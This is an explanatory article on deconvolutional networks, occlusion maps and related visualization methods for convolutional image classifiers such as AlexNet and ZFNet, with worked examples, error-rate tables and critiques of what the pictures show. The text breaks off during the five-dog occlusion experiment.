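# Deconvolutional networks and gradient-based visualization of convolutional networks, 2013 to 2016

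## Convolutional networks in 2013 and the problem of reading their inner layers

A convolutional network is a program that classifies images using small pattern detectors, called filters, which it learns from labelled examples. Deconvolutional networks and gradient-based visualizations are techniques, mostly introduced between 2013 and 2016, for turning the activity inside such a network into pictures. Some lay a heatmap over a photograph. Others synthesize an image that a chosen part of the network responds to strongly, or rebuild a photograph from the numbers that one layer computes. Researchers mainly concluded from these pictures that the networks combine edges into textures, then parts, then objects. Analyses from 2016 onwards complicated this conclusion by showing that some of the techniques with the sharpest-looking pictures produce much the same picture whichever part of the network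 they are used to visualize.

### The result that needed explaining

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now called AlexNet, in the annual ImageNet competition, where programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The usual measure is top-5 error, the fraction of test images whose correct label is not among the program's five highest-ranked labels. In ImageNet's official results, the Toronto entry trained only on the supplied images had an error of 16.4%, and the best entry from any other team had 26.2%. (The unrounded figure is 26.172%, but Zeiler and Fergus (2013) give 26.1% in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*.) The 16.4% came from averaging the predictions of five networks. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural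 Networks* that a single network had an error of 18.2%. With extra training data, the team reduced the error to 15.3%.

The other leading teams had used features designed by people. The runner-up combined several standard descriptions of local texture, shape and colour and trained a simple classifier on them. A team from Oxford took a similar approach and had an error rate of about 27%. Three of its four members, Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman, invented one of the main visualization methods a year later. People who design features by hand can explain what they measure, but AlexNet's features depend on 60 million learned parameters that nobody chose.

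Computer vision researchers had complained for years that neural networks offered little insight. According to the prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the field's leading conference once rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, because a neural network "provided no insight into how to design a vision system". The 2012 result settled the argument about performance but did not answer this complaint. Zeiler and Fergus called the situation "deeply unsatisfactory", partly because an engineer who doesn't know why a network works can improve it only by trial and error.

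### From pixels to class scores

AlexNet takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which amounts to three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Its first layer has 96 filters. Each filter is a block of 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. The network lays the block over a patch of the image, multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and then moves the block four pixels along and does the same again. For filter $k$ at grid position $(i,j)$ the result is

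$$a_k(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{u,v,c} w_k(u,v,c)\,x(4i+u,\;4j+v,\;c)\Big),$$

where $x$ is the image, $c$ runs over the three colours, and $u$ and $v$ run over the 11 rows and columns of the filter. The outer function, $\max(0,\cdot)$, is the ReLU (rectified linear unit). It keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

The grid of results for one filter is called a feature map, or channel, and each position in it is a unit, or artificial neuron. A filter uses the same weights at every position, so the feature map of a filter that matches vertical edges has high values wherever the image has a vertical edge.

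AlexNet applies max pooling after three of its five convolutional layers. Pooling keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood of a feature map and discards that value's exact position. The neighbourhoods are two positions apart, so the map shrinks to about half its height and width. A normalization step after each of the first two layers also damps a unit's response when other maps are active at the same position. Each later convolutional layer processes the previous layer's feature maps much as the first layer processes the image's colour channels. The fifth layer has 256 maps of 13 × 13 units.

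Three fully connected layers follow, in which every unit takes a weighted sum over all the outputs of the layer below. The first two have 4,096 units each. The last has 1,000, one per category, and its outputs are the class scores, or logits. The softmax function turns the scores $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c=\frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{S_k}}.$$

All 1,000 class scores appear in the softmax denominator, so the probability of "leopard" can rise just because the score of "jaguar" has fallen. The "leopard" score is therefore better than the probability for visualizing what favors "leopard" itself.

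A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it, and its size depends on the filter sizes and step lengths. In the first layer it is 11 pixels wide. A pooled value covers three first-layer units spaced four pixels apart, so its receptive field is 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels wide, and neighbouring pooled values lie 8 pixels apart. A second-layer filter spans five pooled values, which gives 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels. The same arithmetic gives 99, 131 and 163 pixels for the third, fourth and fifth layers. A fifth-layer unit's receptive field is therefore nearly three quarters as wide as the input, and that of a unit in the fully connected layers is the whole input.

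### Gradients for weights and gradients for pixels

The weights start out random. The network processes a labelled image, and a loss function measures how far its output is from the label. The usual loss for classification is $-\log P_c$, where $P_c$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class $c$. Backpropagation, which several groups worked out in the 1980s, then computes how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. These derivatives form the gradient. The training program changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next images. Training AlexNet took about 90 passes through 1.2 million images, which lasted five to six days on two graphics processors.

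Backpropagation can be worked through by hand in a toy network with a single pixel $x$, a weight $w$ leading to a ReLU unit $h=\max(0,wx)$, and a weight $v$ leading to a class score $S=vh$. With $x=0.5$, $w=2$ and $v=3$, the forward pass gives $h=1$ and $S=3$. In the backward pass, the signal that returns to the unit is 3, because a small change in $h$ changes $S$ three times as much. Multiplying this signal by the pixel gives the derivative for the weight, $\partial S/\partial w = 3\times 0.5 = 1.5$, and multiplying it by the weight gives the derivative for the pixel, $\partial S/\partial x = 3\times 2 = 6$. If $w$ were −2, the ReLU would output zero, and both derivatives would be zero because a small change in $x$ or $w$ would not affect the score.

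Training doesn't require the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, but computing it takes almost no extra computation. Even in a large network, one backward pass gives this derivative for every pixel. A researcher can plot the values as a map of where the score is most sensitive. She can also change the pixels slightly in the direction of the gradient and repeat until the score is high. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes this as the training procedure, except that it changes the image while keeping the weights fixed.

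A gradient only describes the effect of small changes to one particular image. A large change switches some ReLUs on and others off, so the original gradient no longer applies.

### Why the first layer is legible and the others are not

A first-layer filter has the same format as a small colour picture, so one can print it. Krizhevsky and colleagues printed all 96 and found stripes at various angles and spacings, along with coloured blobs. They had split the network across two graphics processors, and in every run the filters on one were largely colourless while those on the other were largely colour-specific.

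Such a print also shows fairly accurately what the unit does. Before the ReLU, a first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of pixels. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) point out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* that, among all patches of a given overall magnitude, the patch proportional to the filter makes this sum largest.

Second-layer filters cannot be displayed as colour images in the same way. In AlexNet, each is a block of 5 × 5 × 48 weights that apply to the outputs of first-layer filters rather than to colours. Printed as 48 tiny grey squares, the weights would not resemble anything in the world. In 2008, Honglak Lee and colleagues visualized second-layer filters in a different kind of network by blending the first-layer filters in proportion to the second-layer weights. Erhan and colleagues object that this keeps only the strongest few connections and skips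 the nonlinear steps between the layers. In AlexNet those steps are the ReLU, normalization and pooling, and they determine which pixels count in a given photograph, so those pixels cannot be identified from the weights alone.

The obvious way to study a unit in an inner layer is to look at the photographs that activate it most. This is a good starting point, and researchers still do it, but it leaves a lot of guessing. Erhan and colleagues list the difficulties: how many images to keep, what they have in common, and which part of each one caused the response. The last is hard to determine when the unit's receptive field is 163 pixels wide. If the top images all show dogs on lawns, the unit may be detecting dogs or lawns.

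### Tools that existed before 2013

Erhan and colleagues proposed to stop searching the dataset and to construct the best input instead. For a unit with activation $h(x)$ they look for

$$x^*=\arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h(x),$$

the input of fixed magnitude $\rho$ that activates the unit most. The method, activation maximization, starts from an image of random pixels, computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, takes a step along it, rescales the image to the average magnitude of the training data, and repeats until the activation stops growing. They tried it on two kinds of network that learn without labels, using handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and patches of natural images of 12 × 12. Third-layer units yielded fragments of digits in the one case and corners in the other. Nine different random starts mostly led to the same pattern, to the authors' surprise, since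 nothing guarantees that such a function has a single peak.

On patches of 20 × 20 pixels, this agreement disappeared. The authors attributed this to the greater variety of larger images and hoped that convolutional networks would cope better. AlexNet's input size of 224 × 224 pixels gave some reason for doubt. Zeiler and Fergus also objected that a single optimal image, even a correct one, contains no information about a unit's invariances, the changes to the input that do not change its response.

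Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, applied the idea to a far larger network. They trained it without labels on frames from 10 million YouTube videos, then searched it for a unit that could distinguish faces from other things. The best unit classified 81.7% of 37,000 test images correctly, while answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%. They chose the unit and its threshold using those same test images, which inflates the score. But the best unit in the same network before training reached only 67.0%, so selection accounts for little of the gain. When they retrained the network without the frames in which a separate program had found faces, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%. Other units detected cat faces and human bodies, but less accurately.

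The optimized image for the face unit looks like a face, and it became one of the best-known pictures of the period. It adds rather little evidence to the test-set scores, which don't depend on it. The network was not strictly convolutional, because each position in the image had its own weights.

A different line of work sought to explain single decisions. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens and colleagues considered a two-class classifier that gives a probability $p(x)$ for the positive class. They defined the explanation of its decision about an input $x_0$ as the gradient of $p$ at $x_0$, whose entries with large absolute values mark the features that influence the decision most. The definition is not specific to images or neural networks, but it requires an output that varies smoothly with the input. For classifiers that output only a label, Baehrens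 and colleagues substituted a smooth estimate. Simonyan and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for their saliency maps.

Deconvolutional networks began as a way to learn features from unlabelled images (Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010, *Deconvolutional Networks*). The model represents an image as a sum of filters placed at various positions, using as few placements as possible, and then treats the resulting maps the same way in the next layer. *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning* (Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus, 2011) added max pooling between the layers and reported edges in the lowest layer, followed in higher layers by junctions of edges, then parts of objects and whole objects. At that time the group considered deconvolutional networks a rival to convolutional ones. Zeiler and Fergus (2010), in *Learning Image Decompositions with Hierarchical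 Sparse Coding*, had written that convolutional networks did less well on difficult data because gradients fade as they pass down through many layers and because training requires an inconvenient number of labelled images. AlexNet's result in 2012 went against this assessment. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus kept the method for mapping features back to pixels, dropped the learning, and used the method to examine a trained convolutional network.

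### Three different questions

All of these tools produce pictures "of what the network has learned", but the different kinds of picture are easy to confuse and are used to answer different questions.

Some methods try to show what a unit responds to in general, across all the images it might receive. One is activation maximization, and another is to collect the photographs that activate the unit most. If the unit is a class score, these methods try to show what the network treats as typical of that class, such as a goose. This is easier for Simonyan and colleagues than it was for Le and colleagues, because Simonyan and colleagues use a labelled classifier, so they know beforehand which output belongs to which class and don't have to search for it.

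Another question is which parts of a particular image mattered for a given output. The explanation vectors of Baehrens and colleagues address this question, as do most heatmaps. A unit may respond to dog faces in general, even when the "dog" score for a specific photograph depends mainly on a leash.

One can also ask what information about the image a layer keeps, whether or not later layers use it. In a small experiment of this sort in the 2012 paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues took the 4,096 numbers in the last layer before the class scores and looked for the training images whose numbers were closest to those of a test image. When the test image showed a dog or an elephant, the closest images showed the same kind of animal, in various poses and often with quite different pixels. This suggests that pose affects the numbers in that layer less than the kind of object does. The layer may still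 keep information about pose, because two vectors can be close together and still differ in a way that allows someone to recover it. Finding out requires trying to reconstruct the image.

The 2013 deconvnet bears on more than one of these questions. Each of its pictures starts from a single activation in a single photograph, but Zeiler and Fergus group the pictures by feature map and take each group to show what the map responds to in general.

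## Projecting an activation back to pixels: the deconvnet and the redesign of AlexNet

Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet runs a trained convolutional network in reverse, using copies of its filters. It starts from one number inside the network, such as a fifth-layer unit's response to a photograph of a dog, and produces a picture that is blank outside that unit's receptive field. Zeiler and Fergus used these pictures to describe what each layer responds to and to look for faults in AlexNet's design. They changed the first two layers based on what they saw, and the new network made fewer errors.

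### The backward pass

The procedure begins with an ordinary forward pass on the photograph, during which the program records the position of the largest value in each pooling region. These positions are called pooling switches. The researcher then picks one activation, sets all others in that layer to zero, and sends the result back down through the layers, applying three operations at each.

Unpooling puts each value back at the position its switch recorded and fills the rest of the region with zeros. Rectification applies a ReLU to the result. Filtering then roughly reverses the convolution, which used each filter to reduce a patch of values to one number. The deconvnet multiplies the filter's weights by a single value and adds the resulting patch to the layer below, summing where patches overlap. This is the same as convolving with a copy of the filter flipped vertically and horizontally,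 usually called a transposed filter.

If $R_l$ stands for the reconstructed output of layer $l$, $U_l$ for unpooling with that layer's switches and $W_l^{\top}$ for its transposed filters, one step down is

$$R_{l-1}=W_l^{\top}\max\big(0,\;U_l R_l\big),$$

and $R_0$ is the finished picture. Where a layer has no pooling, $U_l$ changes nothing. AlexNet pools after its first, second and fifth layers, so a signal that starts at a fifth-layer unit, before that layer's pooling, passes through the filters of layers 5, 4 and 3 before it meets a switch. The deconvnet simply leaves out the normalization steps on the way down, as Zeiler and Fergus note in the 2014 conference version of their paper.

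### An example small enough to do by hand

For example, applying the filter (1, −1, 2) to the first three pixels of the one-dimensional image (1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0) gives 1 − 2 + 2 = 1. Moving the filter along one pixel at a time produces the feature map (1, 3, 2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Max pooling over pairs keeps the 3 from the first pair and the 2 from the second. The switches record that the 3 came second in its pair and the 2 came first.

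To visualize the 3, set the 2 to zero and unpool, which gives (0, 3, 0, 0). There is nothing negative to remove. The transposed filter then multiplies (1, −1, 2) by 3 and places the result from the second pixel onwards:

$$(0,\;3,\;-3,\;6,\;0,\;0).$$

The projection has the shape of the filter, not of the pixels that produced the 3, which were 2, 1 and 1. With only one layer, this would be true for every image, because the image affects only the pattern's strength and position. If the 3 had come first in its pair, it would have projected to (3, −3, 6, 0, 0, 0).

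Rectification starts to matter with a second layer. Suppose a second-layer unit weights the two pooled values by 2 and −1, so its activation is 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4. On the way down, the transposed weights turn this 4 into 8 for the first pair and −4 for the second. The switches place these as (0, 8, −4, 0), the ReLU removes the −4, and the resulting picture is (0, 8, −8, 16, 0, 0). The fifth pixel is blank in this picture, although brightening it would raise the second pooled value and so lower the unit's activation.

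A deconvnet therefore leaves out the parts of the image that held the response down. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe it as reversing the path of excitatory stimuli. Zeiler and Fergus justify the rule by arguing that a ReLU network's feature maps are never negative, so their reconstructions shouldn't be either. They also tried the rule of ordinary backpropagation, which blocks the signal wherever the ReLU output zero on the forward pass, but rejected it because the pictures were "significantly less clear". A clear picture isn't necessarily a faithful one, though, and later analyses found that deconvnet images depend only weakly on the chosen unit.

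### What a projection is not

Zeiler and Fergus warn twice that the projections are not samples from the model. AlexNet classifies images and has no process for generating them. Each projection comes from one real photograph, because unpooling needs the switches recorded when the network processed that photograph.

A projection also does not recover the photograph, because pooling discards the smaller values in each region, rectification discards the negative part of the signal, and a transposed filter is not the inverse of the filter. Zeiler and Fergus described the transposed filters as a way to "invert" the convolution in the 2013 preprint, and changed this to "approximately invert" in the conference version.

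Even so, the pictures look like pieces of the original photograph, which Zeiler and Fergus attribute to the switches. In their redesigned network, the first pooling stage has 96 maps of 55 × 55 regions, or about 290,000 switches for each photograph, and the second adds about 43,000. Only the switches within a unit's receptive field affect its projection, but they still carry much of the photograph's layout into the picture. Some of the detail that a viewer credits to the unit therefore comes from the photograph through the lower layers.

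Zeiler and Fergus also acknowledge that each projection covers only a single activation, while a layer represents an image through many units at once. A convincing picture of one unit therefore doesn't show what the active units represent together.

### Nine activations for each feature map

A single projection can also depend on which photograph happens to activate the feature map most strongly. When Zeiler and Fergus tracked the strongest activation of various feature maps during training, the projected images sometimes changed abruptly because a different photograph now produced the strongest activation.

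For each map in the fully trained network, Zeiler and Fergus found the nine strongest activations across ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 labelled photographs kept out of training, and projected each one down to pixels separately. They print the projections beside the matching patches of the photographs. For layers 2 to 5 they show a random subset of the maps, which is reassuring, since a hand-picked selection would probably have looked better than the average.

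Zeiler and Fergus had objected that activation maximization produces one optimal image, which contains no information about a unit's invariances. Showing nine projections together is meant to meet that objection. Whatever the nine have in common is a candidate for what the map detects, and their differences indicate what it tolerates. The patches are included for comparison because they contain everything in the unit's field of view, relevant or not. For one fifth-layer map, the patches seem to have little in common because the foreground objects are all different. The projections show the grass behind those objects, which a viewer could only have guessed at from the patches alone.

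The grass map makes the method look useful, but the interpretation depends on whether the projection found the right part of each patch. Zeiler and Fergus checked three other projections by covering parts of the photographs, but they report no such check for the grass map.

Nine activations are also a very small sample. A fifth-layer map has 13 × 13 = 169 units, so it produces about 8.5 million activations over the validation set, and the display covers roughly one in a million of them. It doesn't show the photographs that activate the map moderately, which could be much more mixed.

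### Two faults in AlexNet

Zeiler and Fergus trained their own copy of AlexNet and found a problem in each of its first two layers. The first-layer filters were a mixture of very high and very low spatial frequencies, with little in between. Spatial frequency is how rapidly a pattern alternates between light and dark, so it is high for fine stripes and low for broad blobs. The projections from the second layer contained aliasing artifacts, which they attributed to the first layer's stride, the four-pixel step between one filter position and the next.

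Aliasing happens when samples are too far apart to capture a pattern. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets*, define it as high-frequency signals degenerating into completely different ones after sampling. For example, stripes that repeat every 5 pixels seem to repeat every 20 when sampled at every fourth pixel. Avoiding this takes more than two samples per repetition, so a stride of 4 misrepresents any pattern that repeats in less than 8 pixels, while a stride of 2 misrepresents only those that repeat in less than 4. AlexNet combined filters for very fine patterns with a long stride, so some of its first-layer maps could contain broad ripples that were not in the photograph, and the second layer had to learn from those maps.

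To fix these problems, Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first-layer filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 and reduced the stride from 4 to 2. The shorter stride follows directly from their diagnosis, but the smaller filters are harder to derive from it, and the paper gives no separate argument for them. With both changes, they report more distinctive first-layer filters, fewer "dead" ones, and second-layer projections without the artifacts.

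The shorter stride makes the first-layer maps 110 units wide instead of 55, which quadruples the number of positions. Zeiler and Fergus also gave the second layer a stride of 2, where AlexNet has 1. Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues, who built a similar network, explain in *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014) that the longer second-layer stride keeps the computing time reasonable. With this stride, the second layer's maps are 26 × 26, close to AlexNet's 27 × 27, and from the third layer on the maps are 13 × 13 in both networks. The redesigned network, which other researchers call ZFNet, therefore shrinks the image as much as AlexNet does, but shrinks it less in the first layer.

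### Error rates and the effect of removing layers

On the validation set, Zeiler and Fergus's copy of AlexNet ranked a wrong label first for 40.5% of images (its top-1 error). Its top-5 error was 18.1%, within 0.1 points of the figure Krizhevsky and colleagues reported. ZFNet reduced these errors to 38.4% and 16.5%. A version with more maps in layers 3 to 5 (512, 1,024 and 512 instead of 384, 384 and 256) reached 37.5% and 16.0%. Averaging five networks of the standard version and one of the wider version gave a top-5 error of 14.7% on the validation set and 14.8% on the test set.

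People usually quote the 14.8% figure, but less than half of the improvement on the validation set comes from the redesign. Of the 3.4-point drop from 18.1% to 14.7%, the redesign accounts for 1.6 points, the wider layers for 0.5 and averaging for 1.3. When five networks were averaged in each case, the test error was 16.4% for AlexNet and 15.3% for ZFNet.

Zeiler and Fergus also removed or resized layers and trained each altered network from scratch. The table gives errors in percent.

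| Network | Training, top-1 | Validation, top-1 | Validation, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, their copy | 35.1 | 40.5 | 18.1 |
| without layers 3 and 4 | 41.8 | 45.4 | 22.1 |
| without layer 7 | 27.4 | 40.0 | 18.4 |
| without layers 6 and 7 | 27.4 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| without layers 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 71.1 | 71.3 | 50.1 |
| with 2,048 units in layers 6 and 7 | 40.3 | 41.7 | 18.8 |
| ZFNet | 33.1 | 38.4 | 16.5 |
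| ZFNet, wider layers 3 to 5 | 18.8 | 37.5 | 16.0 |
| ZFNet, wider layers 3 to 5, and 8,192 units in layers 6 and 7 | 10.0 | 38.3 | 16.9 |

Layers 6 and 7 are the two large fully connected layers, which contain most of AlexNet's parameters. Zeiler and Fergus write that removing both "only gives a slight increase in error". Their numbers don't support this well, since the top-5 error rises by 4.3 points, well over twice the improvement from the redesign. The description fits removing layer 7 alone, which raises the top-5 error by 0.3 points and slightly lowers the top-1 error.

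Removing layers 3 and 4 raises the error by 4.0 points. If the two increases simply added up, removing all four layers would give an error of about 26%, but the actual figure is 50.1%. That network's top-1 error is about 71% on both the training and validation images, so it is underfitting. Zeiler and Fergus conclude that overall depth matters more than any particular layer. This is reasonable, although the four-layer network also has far fewer parameters than AlexNet, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of parameter count. The network in the bottom row overfits, with training error falling to 10.0% while validation error rises.

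None of these experiments uses a picture. They would be just as informative if the deconvnet had never existed.

### The 2013 ImageNet contest

Zeiler entered the 2013 contest twice, once with Fergus under the name ZF and once as the only listed member of Clarifai, his company. According to ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*, Clarifai won with a top-5 error of 11.74% using only the supplied training images and 11.20% using extra data. The National University of Singapore had 12.95%, and ZF came next with 13.51%.

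Both of Zeiler's team descriptions credit the deconvnet. The ZF entry states that visualization "assisted" the choice of architectures. The Clarifai entry goes further, claiming that visualization clarified what makes the model perform and that "from this a powerful architecture was chosen". The organizers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), also attributes Clarifai's architectures to the visualization technique. These accounts are probably the source of the deconvnet's reputation as the tool that won ImageNet.

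There is little public evidence for that claim. ImageNet lists Clarifai's best single network at 12.54%. Zeiler and Fergus's best published single network had 16.1%, and *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) lists both results. The difference of about 3.6 points is more than twice the gain from the published redesign. Clarifai's description gives the parameter count (65 million) and training time (ten days on one graphics processor) but not the filter sizes or strides, so readers can't tell which changes produced the improvement or whether a visualization suggested them.

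*Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Image Classification* (Howard, 2013) describes an entry that finished 0.04 points behind ZF without using a deconvnet. Howard relied on more varied cropping and colour changes of the training images, more views of each test image, and networks working at several resolutions. Zeiler and Fergus remark that his techniques could easily be combined with their architecture.

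### How much credit the pictures deserve

ZFNet's 1.6-point advantage over the copied AlexNet is the best evidence that the visualizations helped, but the two networks differ in several ways. Zeiler and Fergus changed the filter size and stride of the first layer and the stride of the second. They also replaced the sparse connections in layers 3 to 5, which Krizhevsky and colleagues had used to split the network across two graphics processors, with dense ones. The visualizations didn't prompt this last change, but it gave those layers more weights, and the network with wider layers 3 to 5 suggests that extra capacity there reduces the error. The published tables include no network with only the shorter stride, only the smaller filters, or only the dense connections.

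Chatfield and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by training a network modelled on AlexNet and one modelled on ZFNet with the same software and training procedure, and with dense connections in both. But the first network has 64 filters in its first layer and 256 maps in each of layers 3 to 5, while the second has 96 and 512. A difference in accuracy could come from the width as easily as from the stride.

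Only one of the two faults diagnosed in AlexNet, the aliasing in the second layer, required deconvnet projections. The other, the missing middle frequencies, was visible in ordinary images of the first-layer filters. So was another fault that Zeiler and Fergus found during training, when a few first-layer filters grew until they dominated the rest. They fixed it by rescaling any filter whose weights exceeded a set magnitude, a step they call crucial.

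Zeiler and Fergus attribute the gain to the new first layers retaining much more information. Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, give some reason to doubt this. They trained CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, on images between 96 and 224 pixels wide, and accuracy rose with image size. When they repeated the experiment but adjusted the first layer's filters and stride to keep its pooled maps the same size, most of the gain disappeared. So beyond a certain minimum, larger images had helped mainly by making the deeper maps larger, and the additional detail mattered little. They add that reducing the stride has roughly the same effect as enlarging the image.

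This alternative does not explain ZFNet's improvement, because ZFNet's deeper maps are no larger than AlexNet's. Only the first layer's maps grew, since the second layer's longer stride cancels the difference. The experiment therefore weakens the original explanation without supplying a replacement, and it makes the dense connections look somewhat more important.

Later work confirms that aliasing is a problem in convolutional networks. Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, found that an image classifier didn't prevent aliasing in its intermediate layers, even though it could in principle have learned filters to do so. The standard remedy is to blur a signal slightly before sampling it, which removes patterns too fine for the sampling to capture. Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional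 Networks*, added fixed blurring filters at various places in ResNet-50, a much deeper network whose first layer has the same filter size and stride as ZFNet's. Blurring at every downsampling step except the first layer raised its top-1 accuracy from 76.49% to 77.47%.

Every variant of blurring that Vasconcelos and colleagues tried in the first layer itself made the network worse, with accuracies between 74.63% and 76.18%. They explain that a 7 × 7 filter is large enough to learn whatever blurring it needs, so an additional fixed blur only destroys detail. AlexNet's first-layer filters were larger still, at 11 × 11, so they also had room to learn to blur, but they mostly learned very fine or very coarse patterns. If fine detail matters that much to a classifier, sampling more densely is a better remedy than blurring, because it reduces aliasing and keeps the detail. Zeiler and Fergus did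 sample more densely, which makes their reading of the second-layer pictures look sound, although nobody can say how many of the 1.6 points came from that change.

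## Covering parts of an image to find what the classifier uses

Zeiler and Fergus checked some of their deconvnet pictures with a much simpler method, in which they covered part of a photograph with a grey square, ran the network again and noted what changed. Repeating this with the square in many positions gives an occlusion map, which shows how the network's output depends on where the square is. The method needs no gradients, switches or transposed filters, and each value in the map directly measures the network's behaviour. The values are harder to interpret, because the network may be responding to the grey square itself as well as to the loss of what it covers.

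### The procedure and its cost

For each position of the square, Zeiler and Fergus recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable label, and the sum of all values in one fifth-layer feature map. They chose the feature map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. Each of the three results can be plotted as a map over the square's positions.

They do not report the size of the square or the distance it moved. For example, a 50-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time over a 224-pixel image has 22 positions across and 22 down, so the map takes 484 forward passes. Halving the step roughly quadruples the number of passes. Computing the gradient for all pixels together takes one forward and one backward pass.

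### Three photographs

The first photograph shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The strongest feature map responds to the dog's face, and both the map's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian" fall when the square covers the face. The top label is "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it changes to "tennis ball" when the square covers the face but not the ball.

In the second photograph, the correct label is "car wheel". The strongest feature map responds to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class is most sensitive to covering the wheel. The third photograph contains several objects, and the correct label is "Afghan hound". The strongest map responds to faces, but the predicted class depends on the dog. For some positions of the square, the top label becomes "mortarboard", "academic gown" or "neck brace".

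Zeiler and Fergus explain the mismatch in the last two photographs by noting that the classifier uses many feature maps. Their own pictures can therefore be misleading, since someone who saw only the projection of the strongest map might conclude that the network recognizes car wheels by lettering.

### Object or surroundings

Zeiler and Fergus conclude from these examples that the network locates objects and doesn't rely only on the surrounding scene. The object clearly matters in all three photographs, but the surroundings could matter too, and three photographs are too few to show how often they do. A map of class scores would also have been less misleading than one of probabilities, because covering the ball can raise the probability of "Pomeranian" just by lowering the score of "tennis ball".

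In *Is object localization for free?*, Oquab, Bottou and colleagues (2015) provided better evidence by training a network on cluttered photographs labelled only with the kinds of object they contain. They kept the first seven layers of a network trained on ImageNet and trained new final layers on two datasets, Pascal VOC (20 kinds of object) and COCO (80 kinds). The network scores every class in each 224-pixel window of a larger image, and each class's highest window score becomes its score for the whole image. Because the labels don't include positions, training doesn't specify which window should score highest.

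A prediction counted as correct if the highest-scoring point lay inside a hand-drawn box around the object or within 18 pixels of the box. The table gives average precision, where 100 would mean that the network always recognized which objects were present and located one of each kind.

| Method | Pascal VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on image labels only | 74.5 | 41.2 |
| Same class scores, but always guessing the image centre | 50.9 | 19.1 |
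| Trained with object locations as well | 72.3 | 42.9 |
| R-CNN, a detector trained on boxes | 74.8 | not reported |

Adding locations to the training data made little difference, so image labels were enough to learn roughly where objects are. The result doesn't transfer directly to AlexNet or ZFNet because Oquab and colleagues' network has a built-in search over windows. It also covers only the position of objects, not their extent. When they extended the method to predict whole boxes on Pascal VOC, average precision was only 11.7 when 50% overlap was required. They attribute this partly to the network's focus on distinctive parts, such as an aeroplane's propeller.

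The same experiments show that surroundings matter for some classes. The network recognized that a COCO photograph contained a baseball glove with an average precision of 86.2, but it had trouble locating the glove. Oquab and colleagues explain that a baseball field is a strong clue. Cutlery and computer equipment show a similar pattern. Penalizing high scores outside the object, to stop the network from learning context, consistently made the results worse.

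Occlusion can reveal this kind of reliance in a single photograph. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, found that hiding a spoon lowered the probability of "chocolate sauce" more than hiding the jar of sauce did. They looked through some of ImageNet's photographs for this class and saw more spoons than jars. Zeiler and Fergus's conclusion is therefore probably right for many classes, but it doesn't always hold for these networks.

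### What a drop in activity confirms

Zeiler and Fergus also use occlusion to defend the deconvnet. The strongest feature map's activity fell when the square covered the part of the photograph shown in that map's projection. They take this as validation of their other projections too, and in the conference version they call the projections "accurate representations of the input pattern that stimulates the given feature map".

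The experiment supports the location each projection marks, but not the pattern it shows there. A grey square hides everything beneath it, so activity would have dropped by the same amount whether the projection showed a dog's face, the outline of its nose or an exact copy of the photograph. The agreement about location is also partly guaranteed, because covering only pixels outside a unit's receptive field can't change its activity, and its projection is always blank there. In ZFNet a fifth-layer receptive field is 139 pixels wide. The activity could still have depended on a different part of the field from the one the projection marked, so the test is good evidence that these three projections mark roughly the right place.

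Testing the pattern would require changing it without hiding the whole region. One could erase only the lines in the projection, then erase a similar amount of other detail in the same place, and compare the drops. Zeiler and Fergus report no such comparison.

### Eyes and noses in five dogs

The 2013 preprint contains another occlusion experiment, which the conference version omits. A convolutional network has no built-in mechanism for matching a part in one photograph with the same part in another, and Zeiler and Fergus tested whether the network learns to do so. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each, such as the left eye.

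For photograph $i$, let $x_i$ be the vector of features in one layer and $\tilde{x}_i$ the same vector after covering the part. The change is $\epsilon_i=x_i-\tilde{x}_i$. The score compares the signs of these changes for every pair of dogs,

$$\Delta=\sum_{i\neq j}\mathcal{H}\big(\mathrm{sign}(\epsilon_i),\,\mathrm{sign}(\epsilon_j)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$, the Hamming distance, counts the features whose signs differ. A low score means that covering the part changes the features in a consistent way.

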